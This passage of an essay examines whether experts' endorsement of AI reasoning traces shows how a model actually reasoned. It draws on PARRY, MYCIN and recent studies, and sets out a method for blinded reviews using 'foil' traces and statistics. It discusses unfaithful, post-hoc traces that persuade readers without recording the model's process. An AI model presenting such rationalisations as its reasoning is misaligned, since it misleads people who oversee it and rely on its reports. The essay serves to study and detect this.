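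Some of the reasons the interviewing psychiatrists gave for their ratings are more revealing than the ratings themselves. One psychiatrist asked the strong version of PARRY whether it had been trying to avoid the underworld, and it replied that no one had any power over gangsters. The psychiatrist noticed that this did not follow and suggested that the patient had become too defensive to answer directly. A simpler explanation is that the program had failed to interpret the question. Experience with real patients had taught the psychiatrist how to make sense of odd replies, which made a fault in the program look like a symptom.

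### Telling the program from the patient

None of these psychiatrists was looking for a program. In *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews*, Colby and Hilf (1972) sent a pair of transcripts to another 100 psychiatrists, explained that one was of a patient and the other of a computer model, and asked which was which. Colby and Hilf also put the question to 100 members of a society for computer scientists, in case psychiatrists knew too little about computers.

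In *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought*, Colby and Hilf (1973) then repeated the test with a version of PARRY that gave its stock replies at random, whatever the interviewer said.

| Readers | Program | Replies | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrists | PARRY | 41 | 21 (51%) |
| Computer scientists | PARRY | 67 | 32 (48%) |
| Psychiatrists | PARRY with random replies | 69 | 34 (49%) |

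All three groups did about as well as chance. With only 41 replies, the true rate for psychiatrists reading the ordinary PARRY could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 67 percent, so the experiment does not rule out that experts have some ability to tell the difference. The readers also had to rely on questions that someone else had asked. Colby and Hilf acknowledged that PARRY would fail a stricter test in which the judges knew both fields and did the interviewing themselves.

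The result for the random version matters most to anyone who wants to learn about a process from a transcript. PARRY used its measures of fear, anger and mistrust to choose a reply, and the random version ignored them, yet psychiatrists could not reliably distinguish either program from a human being. As *Validation* points out, when a random model passes a test, "it strongly suggests the test is weak."

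Psychiatrists noticed differences when asked about particular qualities. Colby and Hilf sent pairs of transcripts to another 400 psychiatrists and asked each to rate the replies on four of twelve qualities. PARRY differed significantly from the patients on seven of the twelve. For example, PARRY seemed angrier and more suspicious, while the patients seemed more delusional, averaging 3.06 to PARRY's 1.51. On thought disorder, or disorganised thinking, PARRY averaged 3.78 and the patients 2.29.

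The random version did even worse. The psychiatrists who had failed to pick it out gave it an average rating of 5.94 for thought disorder, compared with 2.99 for the patients. They saw that something was wrong with its replies, but people with paranoia can also sound disorganised, and the psychiatrists did not take the problem as a sign that it was the computer.

"That is how I would think" is as general a judgment as a guess about which patient is the computer. The physician may have noticed that a trace includes too many diagnoses, or lists them in a strange order, and endorsed it anyway because it still seemed like something a colleague might think. More specific questions would reveal such differences, but even a perfect score on all twelve qualities would not have shown that PARRY worked the way a patient's mind does.

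### What the simulation explained

Colby and colleagues drew much the same distinction in 1971. They said that successfully imitating a patient's conversation was a good first step towards explaining paranoia, but that an explanation had to meet further requirements. PARRY might show a new property that researchers then found in patients, pass a new test, or turn out to have a property only recently discovered in patients. Or a change that made the program less paranoid might suggest a treatment that worked on people. The researchers admitted that they were still some way from meeting any of these requirements. The 1972 paper made the bolder claim that describing the structure of a successful simulation provided a theoretical explanation of the processes it simulated.

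One objection that Colby (1974) answered in *Ten Criticisms of PARRY* was that the program's conversation might match a patient's without the same mechanisms being involved. He agreed, and called this a truism in artificial intelligence. He argued that researchers have to make plausible guesses about a mechanism nobody can observe directly, and that they should treat those guesses as analogies and gain confidence in them through further tests.

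He also gave an example of such a test. PARRY's design reflected a theory that paranoid thinking is a way of avoiding humiliation. If the theory is right, people who become less sensitive to humiliation should also become less paranoid. A clinician could test this, and the result would not depend on whether anyone thought PARRY's transcripts were realistic. Such a test would come much closer to establishing construct validity than any of the transcript experiments.

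Another criticism was that PARRY sounded paranoid only because its programmers had written paranoid sentences for it, which would make the theory about humiliation unnecessary. Colby considered this a serious objection, but replied that the program still needed rules for choosing among the sentences, since psychiatrists found the version that chose them at random much more disordered. This shows that some rules were necessary, but not that PARRY's were the right ones.

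The same objection applies with more force to language models, which have so many physicians' explanations to imitate.

### Which sentence influenced which

A physician who reads a trace to learn how a model reasoned must also work out which parts of it mattered. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can do this. The traces came from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 solving simple school mathematics problems. Readers saw a trace up to a certain sentence and had to say which of four earlier sentences had influenced that sentence.

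To find the correct answers, the researchers removed one earlier sentence at a time, left the rest of the trace in place, and had the model write the target sentence again. The model always chose the most probable continuation, so chance could not cause a difference. Another language model then rated how similar the new sentence was to the original, from 0 to 10. The researchers counted the removed sentence as an influence on the target if the rating was 2 or less and as no influence if it was 8 or more, and they left out the cases in between. They checked 200 ratings by hand and agreed with all of them.

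Eighty people answered 50 of these questions, with the model's alternative sentence as a hint. On average they were right 29 percent of the time, when guessing would have given 25 percent, and nobody scored above 48 percent. Taking longer over a question did not help. On 25 of the questions, at least half the readers chose the same answer, and that answer was right 40 percent of the time. (The paper's summary gives 42 percent, which is impossible with 25 questions.)

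The readers scored 20.9 percent on Qwen-3's traces, which is worse than chance, and 37.8 percent on DeepSeek-R1's, which is better. The score below chance suggests that they relied on ideas about how the sentences in a trace connect, rather than guessing, and that for Qwen-3 these ideas often led them to the wrong sentence.

In one test question, a runner does three 60-metre sprints, three times a week, and the model has to work out the total distance. The target sentence states that each sprint is 60 metres. A sensible reader would probably choose the earlier sentence that gives this distance, but the correct answer is a sentence about breaking the problem down step by step. Without that sentence, the model starts writing about what it should find first.

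The runner's question also gives the distance, so the model could still find it there after the researchers deleted the sentence that repeated it. Deleting facts from medical cases has the same problem when a case states a fact twice. The test therefore identifies the sentences that changed what the model wrote next, which may not be the sentences its answer depended on. Readers who chose the sentence about distance were wrong about which sentences changed what the model wrote, but they may have been right about which ones its answer depended on.

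The participants may also differ from expert reviewers. Levy and colleagues recruited them online and required a bachelor's degree, but did not select for expertise. All of them could presumably do the arithmetic, and those with a scientific or technical background scored no better than the others. That makes it doubtful that knowing the subject helps much, but nobody has given physicians the same test with medical traces.

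Readers also often disagree with each other about which steps matter. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) asked 50 people recruited in university classes which step of a trace led most directly to the answer. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement among the participants ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, depending on how the trace was laid out.

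### Liking a trace and checking it

Lim and colleagues were mainly interested in layout. They had GPT-5 solve problems in six formats, including an ordinary chain of thought, a plan followed by its execution, and a series of smaller problems. They then planted one mistake in some of the traces and asked people to find it. The table shows three of the formats.

| Format | Chose it as their favourite | Saw a mistake in a correct trace | Found the planted mistake |
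|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Plan, then execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |

The researchers conclude that people prefer structured formats but check plain ones better. The evidence for the preference is slight, because 26 and 22 percent of 50 people are only 13 and 11 people. The gap in false alarms, 7.7 against 19.2 percent, may also be only two false alarms against five, because each person checked one trace in each format and some of those contained mistakes. The difference in finding the planted mistake is much larger. At the least, people's favourite format was not the one they checked best, so a reviewer who finds a neatly organised trace easy to follow might still miss an error in it.

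Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, examined how a trace affects people who cannot check the answer themselves. They asked high-school graduates to judge whether DeepSeek-R1's answers to problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam were right. Half of the answers were wrong. Each group of 25 participants saw either the answer alone or the answer with one of four additions.

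| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues' figures do not support their claim that traces significantly increased false trust. People who saw the trace accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw only the answer, and accepted right answers more often. The researchers measured false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, which was 41.9 percent in the trace group and 47.3 percent in the group with no explanation. With 25 people in each group, most of these differences are too small to mean much.

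Another result from the same experiment bears more directly on endorsement, because it shows that people can feel they understand how an AI reached its answer after reading an explanation that doesn't record the process. When asked whether each explanation had helped them understand that process, people said yes most often for the arguments for the answer, at 83.0 percent, compared with 56.5 percent for the traces. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written those arguments afterwards to defend existing answers, so they could not be a record of how DeepSeek-R1 worked.

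People accepted the answer 86.7 percent of the time when they found the trace helpful, and 35.6 percent of the time when they did not. Their judgements were less accurate when they found the trace helpful (55.8 percent correct, compared with 66.7 percent).

An expert reviewer should know the subject better than these participants did, but an AI's argument can also change people's judgments on subjects they know well. For *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 ratings of answers to questions about everyday life, such as where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. People rated each answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely) after reading an argument by GPT-4o for it, against it, or both.

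Arguments for a wrong answer raised its average rating by nearly half a point. Arguments against a right answer lowered its rating by more than a full point. One such argument was that the bedroom is a poor place to listen to the radio because many people share a bedroom. Arguments for a right answer also lowered its rating, by between a quarter and half a point. The researchers suggest that when somebody argues that an obvious fact is plausible, people begin to wonder whether it is more doubtful than they had thought. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so some of the change may reflect different raters. That would not explain why arguments for and against the same wrong answers moved the ratings in opposite directions.

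A physician who reads an AI's reasoning trace before forming her own view could be influenced by it. When she then compares the trace with her own thinking, some of that thinking may have come from the trace.

### Radiologists who did better with an explanation

Reading an AI's reasoning can also make experts more accurate. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 real cases from short descriptions and scans. One group worked without AI. The others received from GPT-4 either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

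The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, with an uncertainty range of about 5 to 19 points. They were also 7.2 points more accurate than the group given the diagnosis with little explanation, and 9.7 points more accurate than the group given the list.

Part of the advantage may have come from better advice. GPT-4's diagnosis was right in 80 percent of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75 percent when it gave only a diagnosis, and 65 percent when it gave a list and only its first choice was counted. When the researchers looked only at cases where the three kinds of advice were all right or all wrong, they found no significant benefit from the step-by-step reasoning. But that comparison left out the cases where the format could have made the most difference, and the step-by-step format still had an advantage in a separate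 analysis that adjusted for the quality of the advice.

Step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4 gave radiologists no clear help in catching its mistakes compared with a diagnosis that came with little explanation. They followed a wrong diagnosis 30.4 percent of the time when it came with the reasoning, and 25 to 31 percent of the time when it came with little explanation. Spitzer and colleagues believe that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise when GPT-4 was wrong, but it did so only in comparison with a list, where radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis in first place between 63 and 80 percent of the time.

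Whether GPT-4's explanation was correct also made little difference to how often the radiologists agreed with its diagnosis. They agreed 90.8 percent of the time when it reached the right diagnosis through sound step-by-step reasoning, and 94.0 percent of the time when the diagnosis was right but the reasoning contained errors. They may have noticed the errors and agreed for their own reasons, but agreeing with the diagnosis did not mean endorsing the steps.

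None of this required the radiologists to learn how GPT-4 worked. If an explanation mentioned a shadow that a radiologist had overlooked, she could look for it on the scan. Seeing it would help her whether the shadow had led GPT-4 to its diagnosis or GPT-4 had added it afterwards as a justification. The experiment is good evidence that a trace can be useful to an expert, but it doesn't show whether the trace is faithful.

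### AI judges in place of experts

Experts' time is expensive, so researchers often have language models judge text instead. *Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?*, a 2026 conference paper, compared expert judges with AI ones. It describes a system that analysed collections of documents on machine learning, hand surgery and defence policy. The system prompted a model to carry out operations from cognitive science, such as identifying hidden assumptions and looking for what was missing. AI judges from three model families consistently scored the system's analyses higher than those a model wrote in response to a single prompt.

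Of four experts who did not know which system had written which analysis, two preferred the simpler analyses because they were more concrete and kept closer to the facts, one preferred the structured ones for their deeper inferences, and one saw no meaningful difference. Four people are too few to show what experts in general prefer. But the AI judges' agreement was no substitute for asking experts, and could have given the false impression that the matter was settled.

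The AI judges were most impressed by how the structured analyses stated hidden assumptions, but the experts who preferred the simpler analyses complained that these assumptions were obvious to anyone in the field. Similarly, a trace that spelled out every decision surgeons usually leave unsaid might seem to a surgeon like a beginner's work, even if it described what she does more completely than she could.

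## Running an expert review that could come out negative

An expert review is evidence only if it could have gone against the AI. The team that built MYCIN evaluated the program three times in the 1970s, with each new evaluation meant to correct faults in the previous one. Their experience is still a good guide to designing a review.

### MYCIN's three evaluations

By 1973 the Stanford team that built MYCIN had run perhaps a hundred cases through it, and the physicians on the project were increasingly impressed. *The Problem of Evaluation*, a later account from the project, explains that the team did not want to rely on anecdotal praise. Edward Shortliffe designed the first evaluation, in which he asked five infectious disease specialists, also at Stanford, to review the program's advice on 15 patients with bacteria in the blood. They approved of just under 75 percent of the advice.

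For a second evaluation, the team recruited five specialists from Stanford and five from elsewhere, paid them a small fee and gave them the patients' charts. MYCIN's rules for these infections had improved considerably by then, but the approval rate was again about 75 percent. The team had hoped that most of the experts would approve of the advice in at least 90 percent of cases.

The apparent ceiling had two likely causes. The specialists knew they were judging a computer and may have held it to a stricter standard. One specialist doubted that it had "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is". Or specialists might disagree so much about treatment that nobody's advice could win much more approval. The team couldn't tell which, because the specialists had not judged any human advice in the same way.

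*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes a third evaluation, which could have come out negative. A physician who did not know how MYCIN handled meningitis chose ten difficult cases of the disease. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty members, a fellow (a more junior specialist), a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment, and the researchers added the treatment each patient had received. Eight specialists from outside Stanford then judged all ten prescriptions for each patient. The prescriptions were in random order and a standard format, and the specialists did not know that one came from a computer. They marked each as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative or unacceptable. In the table, the first two marks count as approval.

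| Source of the prescriptions | Ratings that approved (of 80) | Cases in which at least five of the eight specialists approved (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 |
| Five faculty members | 42.5–62.5% | 3–5 |
| Fellow | 60% | 5 |
| Treatment the patient received | 57.5% | 7 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 |

MYCIN did at least as well as the best specialists, but it beat the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80, which does not show that it was better. The student's low score shows that the reviewers were not approving everything.

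Letsinger, who also worked on NEOMYCIN, reanalysed the ratings in 1979. He found that two reviewers agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59 percent of the time. When a reviewer's own prescription matched one of the ten, an average of 70 percent of the other reviewers had approved of it. A target of 90 percent was therefore unrealistic. The earlier evaluations concerned a different kind of infection, so the comparison is inexact, but disagreement among specialists could explain most of the ceiling on approval.

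All three evaluations assessed MYCIN's advice, not its reasoning. In the third, the reviewers saw only drugs and doses, and the team had never meant the program to simulate human problem solving in any formal way. MYCIN's high score is compatible with Clancey's finding that its rules left out much of the physicians' strategy. Researchers can use the same design to review traces, but they need additional safeguards because a trace can persuade reviewers in ways that a list of drugs cannot.

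### State the claim and record the experts first

The organisers should first write down how closely they claim the model's reasoning matches a human expert's. For patients who become breathless after surgery, they might claim that the model considers the same diagnoses as a hospital physician and uses the same findings to choose among them, though not necessarily in the same order. Otherwise, each reviewer will apply her own standard, and the organisers can later adopt whichever standard gave the best result.

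Researchers should also say whether their claim is about a model in general or about individual traces. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports how two chemistry experts rated the same 60 traces for predictive reasoning. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.94 when averaged over each model's three traces, but only 0.65 for individual traces. Experts can therefore agree about which models reason well and still disagree about a particular trace.

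The experts should solve the cases themselves, thinking aloud, before they see any traces. Otherwise a reviewer may take ideas from a trace and mistake them for her own. MYCIN's third evaluation had this weakness. The form asked the specialists to write down their own treatment before turning the page to see the ten prescriptions, but nothing stopped them from looking ahead. The MYCIN team suspected that looking ahead partly explained why the specialists' own choices won more approval than those of the Stanford faculty. Software can now prevent this by locking an answer before it shows the next page.

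The recordings also provide human reasoning to mix in with the AI's and a simple check on the reviewers. If a physician reads a transcript of her own reasoning some weeks later and says it does not match how she thinks, her verdicts on the AI's traces are weak evidence.

### Choose cases that could expose a difference

The sample needs unusual cases, since a model and a physician may differ only on those. Yu and colleagues varied their sample by allowing at most three cases of viral meningitis and requiring at least one case each of the viral, bacterial, fungal and tuberculous forms. A review of breathless surgical patients might include some with fat embolism but no petechiae, some with petechiae from another cause, and some whose notes don't mention the operation.

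Hard cases also make the experts disagree more, and a sample chosen for difficulty can't show how often the model matches them on routine ones. It is better to add a random sample of those and report the two sets separately. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, used 79 randomly selected emergency patients from a Boston hospital and took each patient's record at three points, from the nurse's first assessment to admission. Dividing cases this way can show whether a model and a physician change their diagnoses at the same point, which an exam question that gives all the information at once cannot.

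Whoever chooses the cases should not know how the model performs on them, since it would be easy to leave out the awkward ones.

### Hide who wrote each trace

Reviewers should see the AI's traces mixed with human ones, without knowing which are which. This prevents prejudice for or against computers from affecting the ratings, and it shows how often experts endorse one another's reasoning.

To hide whether diagnoses came from a person or an AI, Brodeur and colleagues reduced each response to a list of up to five diseases and spelled out the abbreviations before two physicians graded the lists. Another physician compared 100 of the lists with the original responses and found one error. When asked to guess the source of each list, each grader answered "can't tell" about 84 percent of the time.

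The researchers concluded that the blinding had worked, but one grader's guesses cast some doubt on that. He guessed correctly for 14.8 percent of the lists and answered "can't tell" for 83.5 percent. If both are percentages of all the lists, he was right about nine times out of ten when he guessed.

A list of diseases contains no reasoning, so a review of reasoning traces can't hide the source by showing only such a list. A physician thinking aloud says things like "Oxygen 81, that's bad", while a model writes full sentences. An editor can give both the same format and a similar length, but turning the physician's fragments into sentences may add connections the physician never made. Someone should check the edited versions against the originals, as Brodeur and colleagues did.

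*Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) describes CaBot, an AI system that presents its own reasoning but disguises its style by imitating the expert discussions of difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Five physicians read CaBot's discussions alongside the published ones and identified the source correctly in 16 of 62 trials (26 percent).

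The physicians scored far below the 50 percent or so that guessing would have given, which suggests that they noticed a difference between CaBot's discussions and the human author's but misinterpreted it. Buckley and colleagues concluded instead that the physicians could not tell the two apart. One physician thought that CaBot had "human speech patterns" and that the human author had "AI speech patterns". The physicians also rated CaBot's discussions more highly, perhaps partly because they believed a person had written them. Organisers should therefore ask for a guess after each rating, and check whether the ratings depend on what the reviewer guessed as well as on who wrote the trace.

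### Mix in foils

A foil is a trace that the organisers include because they know it doesn't show how the model reached its answer. They use foils to measure how often reviewers endorse such traces. A physician who endorses a foil may be right that it matches her own reasoning. But if she endorses foils as readily as other traces, her endorsement isn't evidence of whether the model reasoned that way.

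The simplest way to make a foil is to have a model answer without writing any reasoning, and then ask it to explain the answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses the term "pre-committed answer" for an answer that a model has settled on before it writes its reasoning. In the foil, the model has also written the answer out before it starts explaining.

Another method is to give the model the answer at the start. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies this method because developers use the traces it produces as training material. The paper describes these traces as linear, confident and unexploratory, but they may look no worse than ordinary reasoning.

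To measure how much the answer steered the writing, they compared the model's uncertainty about each next token with and without the answer in view:

steering = average of [H(next token, answer hidden) − H(next token, answer visible)],

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the model is sure what comes next. Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end made the trace share fewer words with the answer, but it increased the steering. Peng and colleagues suggest that a model has to keep track of an answer in order to avoid it. That is a problem for training, but it is useful for making foils, because it produces text that depends heavily on the answer without giving this away.

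People can write foils too. A physician could read the hip patient's notes together with the diagnosis, then explain how one would arrive at it. Buckley and colleagues left out published discussions whose authors already knew the diagnosis. A review of reasoning could use such discussions as foils, to test whether experts can tell a record of someone's thinking from a convincing account written afterwards.

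The foils should resemble the other traces in length, style and accuracy. If most of them reach the wrong diagnosis, reviewers can reject them without considering the reasoning. The best foils come from cases that a model gets wrong by itself but right when given the answer. In tests by Afolabi and colleagues, a correct hint changed a model's answer from wrong to right on roughly ten questions per model.

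### How to know that a foil is a foil

When a model is given the answer, the answer comes before the trace. The trace isn't necessarily misleading, because the model might have diagnosed fat embolism from the petechiae anyway, and its explanation might then describe what it normally does. Using cases that the model repeatedly gets wrong by itself avoids this problem. If it cites the petechiae only after someone has supplied the diagnosis, the petechiae were not enough to lead it to that diagnosis.

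The alternative is to collect ordinary traces and have people judge which are unfaithful. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *FaithCoT-Bench* with more than 1,000 traces that four models had written about logic, mathematics, biology and common misconceptions. Two specialists in AI reasoning first labelled every trace separately, recording how confident they were and which steps were at fault. They then discussed the traces they disagreed on or were unsure about, and finally checked each other's labels against a list of eight signs of unfaithfulness, such as skipping a necessary step or discussing only the evidence for the chosen answer. They discarded any trace they still could not agree on.

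Their final agreement was between 0.81 and 0.97 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But if these figures describe the labels after the discussions, they are weak evidence of how often two people would agree when reading separately. Two people can also agree on a wrong label. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the signs are a substitute for the model's internal process, which nobody can observe.

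In one of their examples, a model was asked what "coma" originally stood for. It wrote that the word comes from the Greek for deep sleep, and concluded that "coma" did not originally stand for anything. The annotators called this unfaithful because they thought the model had overturned its earlier reasoning without explanation. But there seems to be no contradiction, since a word borrowed from Greek is not an abbreviation.

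Shen and colleagues also tested automatic ways of detecting unfaithful traces. An AI judge that read the trace usually matched the human labels better than experiments such as inserting mistakes did. Those experiments have weaknesses, but the labels may also depend more on how a trace reads than on what produced the answer.

Constructing foils for a review is safer than selecting them with such labels, mainly because the labels pick out the unfaithful traces that a careful reader can recognise. Reviewers might reject all of these and still endorse smoother unfaithful traces. The annotators also judged 52 percent of the traces with wrong answers unfaithful, compared with 23 percent of those with right answers, so a random selection of "unfaithful" traces would contain too many wrong answers.

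### Ask about particular steps

Psychiatrists who could not pick out PARRY still noticed differences when Colby and Hilf asked them about particular qualities. Reviewers of a trace should likewise get specific questions instead of "Does this match how you think?" For the hip patient, the form might ask:

1. Which of the listed diagnoses would you have considered?
2. Which finding would have decided the matter for you?
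3. Does the trace rely on any finding that you would have ignored?
4. Does it leave out anything that you would have used?

The organisers can then compare her answers with her own recording, which a general endorsement would not allow.

In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), two groups of Korean lawyers similarly read AI predictions of court decisions. For each legal issue in a case, they recorded whether the model had mentioned it and whether it had reached the right conclusion about it. This makes disagreements easy to locate, but the lawyers were comparing the model's answers with the court's decision, not with their own thinking. Jiang and colleagues also recommend turning general scores into yes-or-no items, and cite a study in which this made twelve AI judges agree with one another considerably more often.

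A review question is useful only if the reviewer can answer it by reading the trace. In *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (2025), five experts each assessed 15 traces from a model called ether0. One quality on their form was "genuineness", meaning no contrived or performative reasoning. A chemist can say that a passage sounds contrived, but she can't tell from reading it whether the model used it to reach its answer.

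The form should also be short. Some reviewers in MYCIN's second evaluation took more than a year to return their booklets. The team finished the third evaluation in less than half the time by asking about fewer things.

### Decide in advance what would count as failure

Before anyone rates a trace, the organisers should state publicly what result would count as failure, because after a disappointing result it is easy to think of reasons why the cases were unfair or the reviewers too strict. MYCIN's team chose a threshold of 90 percent without knowing how often specialists approved of one another. A sensible threshold would be relative to how often reviewers endorse the human traces. For example, the organisers might say that the claim fails if reviewers endorse the AI's traces at least 10 percentage points less often than their colleagues' traces.

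They also need a limit for foils, and this depends on how many they use. Suppose the reviewers see 20 foils and endorse none. Their true rate of false endorsement, meaning the share of all such foils that they would endorse, could still be well above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of endorsing none of 20 is (1 − p)²⁰. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14.

If reviewers endorse none of 20 foils, their true endorsement rate for such foils could still be as high as about 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. One endorsement would raise this upper limit to about 22 percent. Getting the limit below 5 percent takes 59 foils with no endorsements.

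The calculation assumes that the 20 results are independent. Four foils about each of five patients would give less information, because a reviewer who misreads one patient's case may make the same mistake four times. The limit also applies only to the kind of foil the organisers used.

### Report every rating

Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 traces.

| | Reviewer B: match | Reviewer B: no match |
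|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer A: match** | 80 | 8 |
| **Reviewer A: no match** | 8 | 4 |

They agree on 84 traces, which sounds impressive. But each of them says "match" 88 percent of the time, so they would often agree even if they paid no attention to the traces. By chance, both would say "match" on 0.88 × 0.88, or 77.4 percent of traces, and both would say "no match" on 0.12 × 0.12, or 1.4 percent. That makes 78.9 percent altogether, after rounding. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement they cover:

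κ = (0.84 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789) ≈ 0.24.

Reviewer B rejected only 4 of the 12 traces that Reviewer A rejected, so the table shows the same problem without any formula. If the reviewers had still disagreed on 16 traces but each had said "match" on half of all the traces, kappa would have been 0.68.

Real studies show similar gaps between percent agreement and kappa. Two physicians who scored an AI's diagnoses for Brodeur and colleagues agreed on 84 percent of cases, with a kappa of 0.66. When they scored its plans for further tests, they agreed on 86 percent, but kappa was only 0.28 because nearly every plan got the top mark. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a person and an AI judge checked 100 traces for any mention of a source's conflict of interest. They agreed on 98, but kappa was 0.49 because so few traces mentioned a conflict. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compares 21 AI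 judges on a common set of questions and gives a kappa of about 0.48 for a judge with 85 percent agreement.

Even careful reviewers can have a low kappa. If nearly all the traces match, reviewers have few chances to agree on a rejection. Foils help by adding traces that they should reject. Even so, no single number is enough, and the organisers should publish the full table of verdicts for each pair of reviewers.

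The people running the review should also publish the individual ratings and note any that are missing. The journal that published MYCIN's third evaluation made the team shorten its analysis, and Letsinger found several problems only by going back to the data. In 15 of the 800 ratings, a specialist had rejected a treatment identical to the one he had chosen. In another 22, a specialist had given different marks to identical treatments for the same patient. The specialists may have been reacting to the doses, which they had been told to ignore. A review of traces can deliberately include a few duplicates to catch such inconsistencies.

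### Signs that a review has gone wrong

Most of these faults leave a mark on the results, provided that the organisers collected the right ratings.

| What went wrong | How it shows in the data |
|---|---|
| Reviewers endorse anything that sounds competent | They endorse foils about as often as other traces |
| Reviewers judge the answer and not the reasoning | They reject traces with wrong answers but rarely object to particular steps |
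| Reviewers think they know who wrote a trace | Their ratings depend on their guesses, even among traces from the same source |
| Reviewers took ideas from the traces | The solutions they call their own resemble the traces more than those of experts who never saw a trace |
| Experts have no common way of solving the cases | They seldom endorse their colleagues' recordings |
| The question is unclear | The same reviewer rates duplicate traces differently |
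| The cases are too easy | Endorsement falls sharply on the unusual cases, or there are none to compare |
| Reviewers get tired | They spend less time on later traces and their ratings become more uniform |
| Someone left out unwelcome results | There are fewer ratings than reviewers multiplied by traces |

The results of the review may not show that the foils were too easy to recognise. If they are easier to recognise than the model's own unfaithful traces, reviewers will reject the foils and endorse the model, exactly as they would if its traces were faithful. Only experiments on the model itself could distinguish the two cases.

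## Working out how much an endorsement shows

Suppose the physician endorses the trace about the hip patient. The strength of this evidence depends largely on how readily she and her colleagues endorse traces that don't match their own reasoning.

Imagine that reviewers endorse 90 percent of the traces that do match and 70 percent of foils, which stand in for all the traces that don't. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. For an endorsement it is

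0.90 / 0.70 ≈ 1.3.

Before hearing the verdict, someone might put the chance of a match at 30 percent. Out of 1,000 such traces, 300 would match and 700 would not. Reviewers would endorse 270 of the 300 and 490 of the 700. Of the 760 endorsed traces, 270 would match, so the endorsement raises the chance of a match from 30 percent to about 36 percent.

If the same reviewers endorsed only 10 percent of foils, they would endorse 270 matching traces and 70 foils. The likelihood ratio would be 9, and an endorsement would raise the chance of a match from 30 to about 79 percent. Multiplying the odds by the ratio gives the same figure more quickly. A chance of 30 percent means odds of 3 to 7, and multiplying by 9 makes them 27 to 7, or about 79 percent.

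| Foils endorsed | Likelihood ratio of an endorsement | Chance of a match after an endorsement | Chance of a match after a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 70% | 1.3 | 36% | 12.5% |
| 30% | 3 | 56% | 6% |
| 10% | 9 | 79% | 5% |

All four rows assume that reviewers endorse 90 percent of matching traces and that the initial chance of a match was 30 percent. In the second row, a rejection is much more informative than an endorsement. Reviewers in that row approve of most traces, but they reject 30 percent of foils and only 10 percent of matching traces, so a rejection divides the odds of a match by three. In the last row, endorsements and rejections are equally informative, since an endorsement multiplies the odds by nine and a rejection divides them by nine.

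When the physician rejects a trace, she is judging a piece of text. The model might weigh surgery and petechiae just as she does but describe this badly, so her rejection counts against the model's process only to the extent that the trace describes that process faithfully.

Real reviews give only rough estimates of these percentages. Nobody has any AI traces known to match an expert's reasoning, so the 90 percent has to be estimated from something similar, such as recordings of the reviewers' colleagues thinking aloud. The figure for foils is also uncertain, because reviewers who endorse none of 20 foils might still endorse 14 percent in the long run, which would make the likelihood ratio about 6.4 rather than infinite.

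The starting probability has to come from other evidence, and it should be lower for a claim about exact steps than for one about considerations. An endorsement with a ratio of 1.3 gives neither a sceptic nor an enthusiast much reason to change their view. A sceptic who starts at 5 percent ends at 6 percent, and an enthusiast who starts at 80 percent ends at 84 percent.

### Ten reviewers who agree

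If ten reviewers endorsed the same trace and their mistakes were independent, their likelihood ratios would multiply. Ten ratios of 0.90/0.70 (about 1.3) multiply to about 12, which would raise a 30 percent chance of a match to 84 percent.

Physicians don't make mistakes independently, however. They have read similar textbooks and taken similar exams, so a foil that sounds right to one will probably sound right to the rest. Suppose 60 percent of foils convince everybody, and each reviewer separately endorses a quarter of the others. Each reviewer still endorses 70 percent of foils overall. Suppose 80 percent of matching traces also convince everybody, and each reviewer separately endorses half of the others. Each reviewer then endorses 90 percent of matching traces.

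All ten reviewers would then endorse about 80 percent of matching traces and 60 percent of foils. A unanimous endorsement would have a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.60, or about 1.33, and would raise the chance of a match from 30 to 36 percent. A single reviewer's endorsement would raise it by almost exactly the same amount.

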